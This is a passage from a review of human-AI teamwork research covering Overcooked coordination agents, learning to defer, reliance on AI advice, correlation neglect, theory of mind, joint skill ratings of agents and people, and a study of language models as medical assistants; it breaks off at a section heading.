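This result is impressive because four of the five competitors had trained in the kitchen used for the test and CECP had not. But the comparison left out E3T, which had outscored cross-environment training in the study by Jha and colleagues, so it is unclear whether CECP would beat the best agent that specialises in one kitchen. The two kitchens in the human study are also standard ones, similar in design to those the generator produces.

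The reason for CECP's success is also uncertain. Its training partners were no more varied than those of other methods. On a scale where 0 means all partners act alike, they averaged 0.30 across the five standard kitchens, compared with 0.31 for fictitious co-play and 0.43 for CoMeDi. Their advantage may be that they could cook in any kitchen, so the new agent could train with different partners and in different kitchens at the same time. The prediction task also matters, since agents trained without it did clearly worse with partners from other training runs. Zhang and colleagues did not test those agents with people.

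They also looked for signs of the partner's skill inside the agent's neural network. A simple classifier could identify from the network's internal activity whether the partner was an early, middle or late version, and it became more accurate as the game went on. This did not work with the original cross-environment agent. When people played, those classified as late reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the classifications matched reported experience only loosely.

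The agent acted differently with partners of different skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, it carried an onion, the nearest pot held one onion, and a pot farther away held two. With a skilled partner, it usually put the onion in the nearest pot, which left one more for the partner to add. With a beginner, it tended to walk to the other pot and complete that soup itself. The agent's internal activity seems to reflect a partner's general skill more than what that partner intends to do next.

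### Adapting during the game

In CECP, the neural network learns how to adapt without being given explicit steps. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, a method that makes the steps explicit. Using recorded games between AI agents, one network learns to compress a stretch of play into a short list of numbers, from which another network can predict the player's next few actions. The method then groups similar lists into a few strategy types and trains a cooperating agent with simulated partners of each type. During this training, the agent is given its partner's type.

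In a real game it does not know, so it gives each type a weight and responds to the type with the highest. After each of the partner's actions, it updates the weight w of each type c in two stages:

v_c = w_c · p_c^η / Σ_k w_k · p_k^η

new w_c = (1 − α) · v_c + α/K

Here p_c is the probability of the action under type c, η sets how fast the agent learns, and K is the number of types. The first line is Bayes' rule when η = 1. The second line takes a small share, α, of the total weight and divides it equally among all the types, so no type's weight ever reaches zero.

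Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are two types of partner, one that moves clockwise 90% of the time and one that moves anticlockwise 90% of the time. A partner makes ten clockwise moves and then changes direction. Without sharing, the agent needs to see eleven anticlockwise moves before the anticlockwise type has the larger weight. With α = 0.05, that type still has a weight of about 3% after the ten clockwise moves, and two anticlockwise moves raise it to about 71%. In their own test, the researchers swapped the partner for a different one halfway through a game, and the version without sharing scored less in the second half because it failed to adjust.

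In the human study, 119 people each played three four-minute rounds in one of three kitchens. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of two comparison agents. One had trained directly with the same kind of partner pool, and the other had trained with simulated partners generated from that pool but not sorted into types. People also trusted TALENTS more than the first comparison agent and found that teamwork with TALENTS flowed better.

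In tests with other AI agents, TALENTS did worse than the simpler agent in Forced Coordination, scoring 57 against 79 with the best training pool. That kitchen already fixes who does what, so identifying the partner's strategy helps less. Unskilled training partners also gave the agent few chances to learn, because neither cook could finish a soup without the other. TALENTS can respond only with what it learned for one of its partner types, so a person who plays in a completely new way gets the response meant for the nearest type.

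### Acting at the same speed

Partners can agree on what to do and still fail because they act at different speeds. In the TALENTS study, the game ran at ten steps a second. An agent could act at every step, but people usually managed only three or four actions a second, so the researchers slowed the agents down.

Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, measured what difference this makes. They took one self-play agent and changed only its speed. In the first study, 91 people played 20 rounds of Overcooked with the agent at full speed. In the second, 85 other people played with it while it waited between actions for as long as people typically do. The researchers compared these mixed teams with pairs of people and pairs of agents, using the ratio

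soups delivered by the mixed team / soups delivered by the better of the other two kinds of team

The ratio was 0.13 at full speed and 0.75 at human speed. A value above 1 would have meant that mixed teams did best, so they fell short even with the slowed agent. Part of the rise comes from the benchmark, because pairs of agents outperformed pairs of people at full speed but only matched them in the second study. Roessling and colleagues conclude that slowing the agent did not improve the team's overall performance.

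Slowing the agent to human speed did change how the partners shared the work. At full speed, people contributed more than the agent to all three jobs: filling pots, plating soup and delivering it. At human speed, the agent took on more of the pot-filling and people did more of the plating and delivering. People were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so some of this difference may have other causes. But it makes sense that a person can fit in with a partner more easily when they can follow what it is doing.

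In self-play, an agent also adapts to its partner's speed. This agent had played only with partners that acted as often as it did, so a person who paused to think was unlike anything in its training. Roessling and colleagues suggest practice with partners of many speeds, which might help in the same way as practice with partners of many skill levels.

### How much a cooking game can show

Overcooked leaves out most of what makes ordinary work difficult. Both cooks can see everything, the reward is known and never changes, there are only six possible moves, and the game lasts minutes. The cooks also can't talk. Two people allowed to speak could solve the lever game by saying "the one on the left", and so could an agent that runs on a language model. Such an agent probably already shares many of people's conventions, because it learned from human writing.

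Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, nearly all of them concerned only with new partners. Yet agents that did well in one kitchen scored zero in another with the same rules, so a good score in the Counter Circuit kitchen is little evidence of how an agent would do in an office. *From Following to Leading* (Li, 2026) introduces ChefBench, a richer and harder version of the game. Players used far more varied strategies than in earlier versions, and a large gap remained between human teams and teams of agents.

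Adding people makes coordination harder too. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), Sheng and Paleja argue that no pool of simulated partners can cover everything a larger team might do. They trained an agent to steer the team towards ways of working that had scored well in practice, and tested it with 30 people in teams of two people and one agent. They report that teams performed better with this agent than with methods that rely only on varied partners. Such an agent leads as well as follows, and its lead helps only if the ways of working it favours also suit the people.

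The objection is therefore a strong reason not to use these scores to predict how agents will perform at other jobs, but it casts less doubt on the explanation for the failures. An agent that practises only with copies of itself has no reason to learn which of its habits are arbitrary, whether it is making soup or editing a report. Talking solves this problem only when one partner notices that there is a choice to discuss, and people seldom mention the conventions they take for granted. Language-model assistants that practise with a single simulated user could pick up private conventions in the same way, which would fit the earlier finding that people liked an assistant trained with a role-playing language model no better than an untrained one.

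## Working out what the partner knows and can do

A cook who has put two tomatoes in a pot adds an onion. The cook may have picked up the wrong vegetable, or may like onion in tomato soup. An assistant that treats every action as a sign of preference will conclude that the cook likes onion even if adding it was a mistake, while one that expects too many mistakes will take out an onion the cook wanted.

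### Telling a mistake from an unusual goal

Suppose 90% of cooks want plain tomato soup and pick up an onion by accident 5% of the time. The other 10% want onion in the soup and pick one up 45% of the time. After one onion, the cook is equally likely to want plain soup or soup with onion, because 0.9 × 0.05 equals 0.1 × 0.45. After a second onion, the probability that the cook wants onion is 90%.

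But some mistakes repeat. A cook who misreads the order as tomato and onion soup will keep adding onions, even though they want to serve what the customer ordered. The assistant needs evidence to tell all three explanations apart.

| What happens next | Slip of the hand | Misread order | Wants onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cook adds another onion | unlikely | likely | likely |
| The cook takes the onion out unprompted | likely | unlikely | unlikely |
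| The assistant reads the order aloud | the cook takes the onion out | the cook takes the onion out | the cook leaves it in |

Reading the order aloud is more useful here than watching for a third onion because it changes what the cook believes without changing what they like. It also helps a cook who misread the order, whereas quietly removing the onions would not correct the misunderstanding.

### Estimating skill from actions

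Whether a cook's action is a mistake depends on the cook's goal, so an assistant that knows neither the goal nor the cook's skill has to infer both together. The clearest evidence about skill comes from steps that every plausible goal requires, such as keeping a pot from boiling over.

Suppose a skilled cook turns the heat down in time 95% of the time and a beginner 60%, and the assistant starts by giving a 50% chance that its partner is skilled. After three successes, its estimate rises to 80%. One failure then lowers it to 33%, because skilled cooks rarely fail at this step. The CECP agent, trained with varied partners in varied kitchens, learned to form a similar general sense of its partner's skill without anyone programming it to.

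To divide up work, the assistant needs to know how good the person is at each kind of task compared with itself. A general estimate of the person's ability is not enough, since someone who cooks well on the stove may still be bad at baking.

### Who should handle which case

Suppose a person and an AI check insurance claims, half of them routine and half unusual. The table shows how often each makes the right decision.

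| Claims | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 70% |
| Unusual | 75% | 90% |
| All | 85% | 80% |

With perfect routing, the AI handles every routine claim and the person every unusual one, and the team scores 92.5%. If every claim goes to the wrong party, it scores 72.5%. When a share r of each kind goes to the better party, the score is

72.5 + 20r

Random routing (r = 0.5) therefore scores 82.5%, worse than the AI alone. The team beats the AI only if more than 62.5% of claims go to the better party. Poor routing is one way a person and an AI with complementary skills can do worse together than the better of the two alone, as often happened in the pooled experiments.

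The 62.5% threshold applies when routing is equally accurate for both kinds of claim. Sending a routine claim to the person loses 25 points on average, while leaving an unusual one with the AI loses 15. If the system never misroutes a routine claim, passing any unusual claims to the person raises the average score above what the AI would get alone.

### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, a program learns which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person. It tries to minimise

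P(the AI keeps the case and is wrong) + P(the AI hands it over and the person is wrong) + c · P(the AI hands it over)

where c is the penalty for taking up the person's time. The best rule is to hand over a case when the person's chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than c. For unusual claims, the difference is 15 percentage points, so the AI should keep everything if c is above 0.15.

*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of choosing which cases an AI hands over to a person. Selective Prediction hands over the cases on which the AI is least confident. This works for the insurance claims, but it doesn't account for the person's accuracy, so the AI would hand over the same claims even if the person got only 60% of them right. Compare Confidence avoids this by training a second model to predict the person's errors. Realizable Surrogate trains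 the AI and the handover rule together, so the AI can concentrate on cases the person finds hard.

To account for a person's skill, an AI needs cases with both the correct answer and the person's own answer. Collecting enough of them can take a lot of work. If someone gets 18 of 20 unusual claims right, the estimated accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Many methods also assume that the person who supplied the training data will receive the later cases. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) instead describes each new person by a small set of cases they have already answered.

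Pesenti and colleagues found good reason to think that a person's accuracy can depend on which cases the AI hands over, contrary to another common assumption. AI systems tend to be less confident about rare kinds of case, so they hand over a larger share of them. In one set of chest X-rays, 3% of the training images showed the rarer diagnosis. When the three methods could hand over about 10% of all images, they handed over 38% to 48% of the images with that diagnosis.

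The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. The images were half smooth for one group, 90% smooth for another, and 90% non-smooth for the third. People who saw mostly smooth galaxies classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% in the balanced group and 79% in the group that saw mostly non-smooth galaxies. Overall accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and about 65% in the other two.

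People seem to have expected a more even mix. After a long run of identical answers, people in the uneven groups were more likely to switch to the wrong answer. Nobody told them the mix might be uneven, but a warning would be easy to try. They also weren't experts and received no feedback, so a radiologist might be affected less. The size of the effect matters for routing. If the person's accuracy on unusual claims fell from 90% to 80%, the perfectly routed team would score 87.5% instead of 92.5%. If it fell below 75%, the AI should stop handing those claims over.

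Workload can change a person's accuracy too. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models people who improve with practice and then tire, and its method accounts for how much work they have already done when deciding whether to hand them the next case.

### Relying on the AI too much or too little

More often, the person sees the AI's answer and decides whether to accept it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of this arrangement:

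accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − b) + (1 − p)qa

Here *p* is the person's accuracy alone and *q* is the AI's. The variable *a* is the chance that the person accepts correct advice after getting the answer wrong, and *b* is the chance that they accept wrong advice after getting it right. The person under-relies on the AI when *a* is low and over-relies on it when *b* is high.

Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time (p) and the AI is right 85% of the time (q). If the person follows the AI half the time, regardless of whether it is right, they score 82.5%. If they accept 70% of its helpful corrections and 30% of its harmful ones, they score 88.3%. The person can therefore score higher than the AI without being very good at judging its advice, as long as they are sufficiently better than chance.

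*Beyond AI advice* also considers an arrangement in which nobody sees any advice. The person and the AI answer separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. With the same figures, and a second person as accurate as the first, this arrangement scores 91.2% but needs the second person in 29% of cases.

Experienced people can be fairly good at judging an AI's advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. For some questions, each team of people agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The people and AI together did better than either did alone. The people missed 3.9% of the opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and in 1.7% of cases they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one from the AI.

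When one of the AI teammates backed a team's wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%. The confidence scores were little help, because when people and AI disagreed, the more confident side was right only about half the time. But explanations that cited specific clues in the question made people more willing to drop a wrong answer.

For other questions, the AI could answer for the team unless the team had muted it, so the team had to decide who would answer without seeing the AI's answer. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but 73% of their decisions to mute came later than the best moment.

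People with little knowledge of their own can do much worse with AI advice than without it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so the results show how people respond to bad advice but don't measure how often they receive it. People working alone were right 27.5% of the time, and those with access to the AI 9.2%, according to IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*. In the first experiment, people working alone declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the AI declined only 6%.

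### Advice that repeats what the person already knows

The formula above treats the mistakes of the person and the AI as independent. When both rely on the same evidence, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient using independent evidence, it is 83.1%.

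But suppose the AI has only reread the scan that the doctor used, and would always reach the same verdict. Its flag then adds no information, so the probability is still 6.5%. A doctor who believes it is 83.1% has counted the scan twice, a mistake that economists call correlation neglect.

The same researchers developed the idea further in a study that MIT announced in November 2026. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, imagine that the person and the AI each hold some clues to a yes-or-no question. Each combines its clues into a score, the logarithm of the odds that the answer is yes. A person who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

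ℓ_H + β · ℓ_A

where ℓ_H is the person's score, ℓ_A is the AI's, and β is how much the person trusts the AI. At β = 1, they take its evidence at face value. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If all clues are equally informative, advice lowers this person's accuracy when two conditions hold:

λ > 1 − β/2

AI's clues / person's clues < (β + 2λ − 2)/β

Suppose a person has ten clues and is right 80% of the time, while an AI has five and is right 72% of the time. If the AI's clues are all new to the person, taking its advice at face value raises the person's accuracy to 85%. If the person already has all five, it lowers their accuracy to 79%, because those clues count double and outweigh the others when they mislead. Giving the AI's advice half as much weight reduces the loss to about half a point, so some distrust can be useful.

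According to WebWire's press release, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a team with high overlap and strong correlation neglect will do worse than either member alone. This goes further than the paper's main theorem, in which advice can leave a person who ignores the overlap less accurate than they were alone or less accurate than the AI, but not both. In the earlier model by Amin and colleagues, which scores numerical estimates instead of yes-or-no answers, a team can do worse than both.

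Kong and colleagues re-analysed ChatBench, an earlier study in which people answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing an answer from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The analysis covers 315 people and 2,199 answers.

| AI | Person and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 78.7% |

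Advice raised accuracy in this data from 61.2% to 82.4% on average, even though people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, the model predicts harm only if the overlap is above about 86%. The highest overlap in any subject was about 20%, in maths, and it was close to zero in physics and moral reasoning. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) explains that the participants knew fewer equations than an advanced AI in physics, but more about human norms in moral reasoning. This data therefore could not test the model's prediction of harm.

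Amin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some situations. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the researchers who ran the experiment attributed this to the radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and ignoring how much the predictions overlapped with what they already knew.

Kong and colleagues also simulated a better-calibrated person, who chose between the two answers whenever they differed. This raised accuracy with GPT-4o from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone, but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. The simulation knew how often each AI got that particular question right. The real participants didn't, but they could read the AI's reasoning, which seems to have been more useful than knowing its accuracy when the AI was weak.

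People trusted a good AI too little in ChatBench and a bad one too much in the film experiments. Both errors could arise because people can't easily tell how reliable the AI is on a given question. In ChatBench, they treated GPT-4o and Llama almost alike.

Training may help people learn when to rely on an AI. MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* describes a program that finds situations where someone trusts an AI too much or too little, states them as rules in plain language and creates exercises from them. The AI can also adapt to the person. Harvard SEAS reports a study with more than 1,000 participants in which reinforcement learning helped an AI adjust its recommendations to each user, and the users' decisions became more accurate.

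### What partners believe about each other

In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe and intend. An agent that could infer its partner's beliefs would know when to read the order aloud and when advice would only repeat what the partner already knows.

Most records of teamwork show what people did but not what they thought. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers both, in a dataset of 2,987 actions from 25 pairs of people. In each pair, the guide had a map with a route on it. The follower's map had the same landmarks but no route, and the follower had to draw the route from the guide's text messages. The researchers interrupted the pairs three times to ask what they were thinking. Afterwards, participants reviewed their actions and recorded why they took each one, whether they thought their partner had understood, and how clear the shared goal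 was.

Participants described about 12% of their actions as repairing a mistake or misunderstanding. Followers could also erase or undo what they had drawn, so the records include visible corrections that help distinguish slips from intended actions. But the records contain no unusual preferences, because the map fixed the goal. A program trained on them could learn to recognise repairs without learning to recognise someone who wants something different.

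The researchers asked language models to predict these answers from the session history. The table gives the range across pairs in which the guide could see the drawing and pairs in which the guide could not.

| Model | Follower: has my partner understood? | Follower: why am I doing this? | Guide: has my partner understood? | Guide: why am I doing this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70–75% | 59–60% | 36–37% | 29–32% |
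| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 71–76% | 55–56% | 45–51% | 27–30% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on ALMANAC | 84% | 65–70% | 40–47% | 28–30% |

The followers' figures are less impressive than they look because "Understood and aligned" made up about 65% of the answers about the partner in the test sessions, counting both roles. A program that always gave this answer would do fairly well. Guides were harder to predict, probably because much of their thinking was about the route and never appeared in a message. Even correct information about beliefs did little to help predict behaviour. When GPT-5.5 received the participant's own account of their thinking, its accuracy at predicting the type of the follower's next action rose by only two percentage points.

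*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether a team does better when the agent reasons about its partner's mind. In the study, 68 people made burgers in a version of Overcooked with an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model. One version of the agent inferred the person's intentions from their actions and messages and adjusted its plans, while the other did not. Each person played three games with each version. Participants were divided into groups that differed in who could send messages. The table shows the average of each person's best score.

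| Who could send messages | Without theory of mind | With theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Giving the agent theory of mind made no significant difference to the scores, but people felt that they and the agent understood each other better. They judged this mainly by the agent's actions, such as whether it avoided repeating work they were already doing. Teams in which both the person and the agent could send messages scored lowest. Most people sent less than one message per game, and many said that writing or reading messages distracted them from cooking.

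The agent's theory of mind did help when its partner was a program that followed fixed rules, raising the average score from 115.5 to 136. This may be because people adapt to an agent that misreads them, as they did to the inflexible self-play agents in the earlier Overcooked experiments, and a fixed program cannot. A stronger model might also make better inferences, and a slower task would leave more time for messages.

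## Measuring a team when the person is part of the system

Any team score combines the agent's contribution, the person's contribution and how well the two fit together. When people adapt to a poor agent, their effort therefore hides its faults.

Suppose agent A succeeds 80% of the time with experts, and agent B succeeds 60% of the time with novices. The agent's contribution is easiest to separate from the person's in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A's teams score 1.39 and B's teams 0.41, a difference of 0.98. If having an expert instead of a novice adds 1.2 to the log-odds with either agent, that more than accounts for the difference, and B is the better agent. A would succeed 55% of the time with novices, compared with B's 60%, and B would succeed 83% of the time with experts, compared with A's 80%.

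We can't tell from the two original scores how much the experts added. If the experts had added 0.5 instead of 1.2, A would be the better agent. The calculation also assumes that experts help both agents equally. Suppose B explains every step, which helps novices but slows experts down, so that B's real success rate with experts is 75%. Experts would then do better with A and novices with B, so no single ranking of the agents would be right for everyone.

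### Designs that separate the contributions

Experiments on augmentation and synergy compare the person alone, the AI alone and both together. This comparison shows whether the team is worth forming, but not where a gain comes from. Many studies leave out the AI alone and compare only people working with and without AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that these studies can't show whether the AI added to the person's work or replaced it. Some tasks also have no solo baseline, because neither partner could attempt them alone.

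Researchers can learn more by varying two factors at once, such as whether a person has a human colleague and whether they have AI. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment at Procter & Gamble, the separate gains from a colleague and from AI add up to 0.61 standard deviations. Pairs with AI gained only 0.39, so the colleague and the AI seem to have supplied much of the same help.

Assigning people to agents at random gives each agent the same share of experts on average, but small groups can still differ by chance. Suppose 20 people try agent A and another 20 try agent B, all drawn from a pool that is half experts. With the original figures, where experts help both agents equally, B's true lead is about 4 points. Chance differences in the number of experts would typically shift the measured lead by about 4 points too, and chance variation in the sessions themselves would add to the error.

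A joint rating estimates the skill of every person and every agent from the same sessions. A person who does well with one agent after another gets a higher rating, and so does an agent if many people do better with it than with the others. This works only if the sessions overlap, with some people using several agents, so that the agents' results can be linked.

### Rating people and agents together

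Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*, applied a joint rating to office work. They recruited 93 American workers with an average of 9.6 years of experience and gave them tasks from their own occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Before each of the 386 sessions, the worker was randomly paired with one of five agents. Two AI judges graded the finished work from 0 to 100. The model behind the rating is

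score = agent's skill + person's skill + random variation

Each rating has a best estimate and a measure of uncertainty, and Bayes' rule updates both after every session. Suppose the system rates an agent at 70 and a person at 5, so it predicts a score of 75, and the team scores 83. The less certain rating should move more. If the variances are 4 for the agent's rating, 12 for the person's and 16 for random variation, the agent gains 8 × 4/32, or 1 point, and the person gains 8 × 12/32, or 3 points. The system treats the other 4 points as luck. (The numbers are invented.)

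Three of the agents use similar text-only interfaces and differ mainly in their language models. The published rating is the best estimate minus three standard deviations, so that an agent with few sessions can't rank high by luck.

| Agent | Rating with people | Average score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| Codex | 71.3 | 78.0 |
| Gemini CLI | 69.6 | 79.4 |

The agents' ranking with people is the reverse of their ranking alone. Their solo scores are only about two points apart, so this is better evidence that solo scores fail to predict the ranking with people than that the best solo agents make the worst partners. The two columns also use different scales, so comparing them can't show whether working with people raised or lowered an agent's score.

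Claude Cowork received the top rating, 76.7. It runs on the same model as Claude Code but has a graphical interface for people who don't write software. An agent's value to a team therefore seems to depend partly on its interface, though the strength of this evidence is less clear. Under the rating model, the probability that Cowork is better than Claude Code is above 99.9%. But when Shao and colleagues repeatedly redrew the sessions at random and recalculated the ratings, Cowork came first in only 71% of the draws. The 71% figure is probably the safer guide, because it relies less on the rating model's assumptions about random variation.

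Teams whose worker was rated in the top quarter beat the same agent working alone 74% of the time, compared with 27% for teams whose worker was in the bottom quarter. Some of this gap arises because the ratings came from the same sessions. The agents working alone also had instructions written by AI researchers, and most workers could not have written instructions as good. Workers who showed more of 11 recognised habits of skilled AI use got somewhat better results (a correlation of 0.26), but the number of messages they sent made no clear difference.

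The formula has no term for how well an agent suits a particular type of person. An agent that is excellent with experts and poor with novices would get a middling rating, and the formula would treat its uneven results as random variation. Adding the term would require many more sessions for each combination of agent and type of person.

### Skill with an AI and skill alone

If working with an AI were just a matter of general ability, a test of people working alone would predict who does well in a team. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tested this with data on 667 people. They used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Their version gives each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with an AI. In simplified form:

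log-odds of a right answer alone = solo ability − difficulty

log-odds with an AI = collaborative ability + AI's ability − difficulty

Two people who each get half the questions right on their own may therefore get quite different results with the same AI. A statistical model that gave each person separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted the answers better than a model with a single ability, by about five standard errors. Access to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points, and access to the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. Both figures compare people with and without AI, so they measure augmentation in the sense used earlier, although the paper's title refers to synergy.

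People with better theory of mind performed better when working with an AI, but not when working alone. In examples from the chats published by Northeastern University, where Riedl works, some participants asked the chatbot to help with "this question" without telling it what the question was. Others said they were bad at maths and wanted an explanation suitable for a 12-year-old. The chatbot gave better answers to people who considered what information it needed.

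*Claims of emergence in AI* reports that the estimated benefit of the AI was close to nothing for someone with a theory-of-mind score of zero, though the uncertainty around that estimate ranges from a substantial loss to a substantial gain. The finding also doesn't show that training people to take the AI's perspective would help, since people who already do so may differ in other ways.

### When a model's score alone is misleading

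AI researchers conventionally consider a problem solved once a system working alone beats people at it. *ai evaluation with humans* calls this the "Replacement Paradigm" and argues for testing human-AI teams instead. A medical experiment shows how much testing the AI alone can miss.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of patients with everyday symptoms. Each person worked through up to two of ten scenarios. For each one, they chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever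 they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer when it worked alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

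The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time on average. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

The table shows information being lost at two points. When tested alone, the models received the full scenario, but participants chose what to tell them. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important details, and the person supplied more later in only 7 of those 16. The models then suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. People had to choose from these mostly wrong suggestions, and their final answers were only slightly more accurate, at 39%.

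A standard medical exam did not reveal the problem. In every comparison, the models scored higher on exam questions about the same conditions than their users did at naming conditions. In several cases, the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. Language models playing the patients also did better than real participants.

The experiment is strong evidence that medical knowledge alone doesn't make a model useful to the public. It is weaker evidence about current systems, because its data date from August to October 2024. Newer models may ask for missing details more often, which could reduce the first loss. They may also give shorter or better-ranked lists, which could reduce the second. Participants read about symptoms instead of having them, so they may have been less careful than worried patients would be.

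The loss isn't always this large. *ChatBench*, which covers 396 multiple-choice questions and 7,336 conversations, also found that a model's accuracy when working alone failed to predict its users' accuracy. In Kong and colleagues' analysis of part of this data, GPT-4o led Llama-3.1-8B by 9.7 points when the models worked alone but by only 5.6 points when people used them. Each question was already complete and had a fixed set of answers, so people had less to leave out than in the medical scenarios.

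### A high reward without cooperation

A good team score doesn't prove that the partners worked together. In Overcooked's Counter Circuit kitchen, one cook can make soup while the other stands still. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures cooperation separately from the reward.

They describe each action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. Two actions by different players are interdependent if

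what the first action makes true ⊆ what the second action needs

where ⊆ means "is contained in". For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter, which makes it possible for the other to pick it up. The exchange counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a soup and the cooks don't simply pass it back and forth.

Thirty-six people played with four agents designed to work with strangers, including one trained by fictitious co-play. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a soup alone, teams with higher rewards also cooperated more (a correlation of 0.81). In Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, the correlation was only 0.19. The agent with the highest average reward in Counter Circuit took part in fewer than two constructive exchanges per game.

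The agents also ignored many opportunities to cooperate. Biswas and colleagues counted an attempt to start an exchange whenever a person did something the agent could have built on, such as placing an onion within its reach. In Counter Circuit, the agents failed to respond to between 70% and 98% of these attempts, and the fictitious co-play agent failed most often. In Forced Coordination, all four agents ignored about 40%. Some of the attempts may have been accidental, since a cook can put down an onion just to free their hands, so the figures probably overstate how often the agents ignored real attempts to cooperate.

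More exchanges aren't valuable in themselves. Two cooks who make as many soups separately as together lose nothing by working apart, and agents rewarded for constructive exchanges during training cooperated more but earned about the same task reward. The measure is useful as a warning, because an agent that ignores offers may do well with a skilled partner in an easy kitchen and fail with someone who needs help.

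### Which partner people like

Scores are also a poor guide to how people will rate an agent. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people each play the card game Hanabi with two of eight agents, four games with each. After each set of games, they rated the agent's teamwork, including its predictability, whether they trusted it and whether it understood their intentions. The researchers then compared these ratings with measures of how the agents played. The table leaves out an agent that moved at random.

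| Measure | Correlation with the teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Variety of the agent's actions | 0.30 |
| Agent's score with agents trained the same way | 0.23 |
| Score of the human-AI team | 0.20 |
| Agent's score with its own copy | 0.17 |
| Agent's score with unrelated agents | 0.05 |

A correlation of 0.20 means that the team's own score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Researchers who study working with strangers often use an agent's scores with unfamiliar agents to predict how it will do with people. The last row gives some reason to doubt this method, because the other-play agent had the best such score of the eight but people gave it low ratings.

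Obvious mistakes seem to matter more than their number would suggest, and players may forgive them less easily than a mediocre final score. Participants could press a button when a move looked questionable. The agent rarely played a card that its information already showed to be unplayable, but those moves accounted for 43% of the presses that followed it playing a card.

These correlations are less certain than they may seem from the number of participants, because most of the measures describe the agents, and there were only seven besides the random one. With so few, one popular agent with an unusual style can change a correlation a lot. Siu and colleagues also doubt that people would want variety everywhere, since those on a production line may want a partner that does the same thing every time.

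For now, researchers have to ask people how a partnership felt. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) developed two questionnaires for this, using data from 409 people. In the paper's Hanabi study, participants learned whether their partner was a person or a program after playing but before giving their ratings, so this knowledge could have affected the ratings but not the games.

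### Tests built around collaboration

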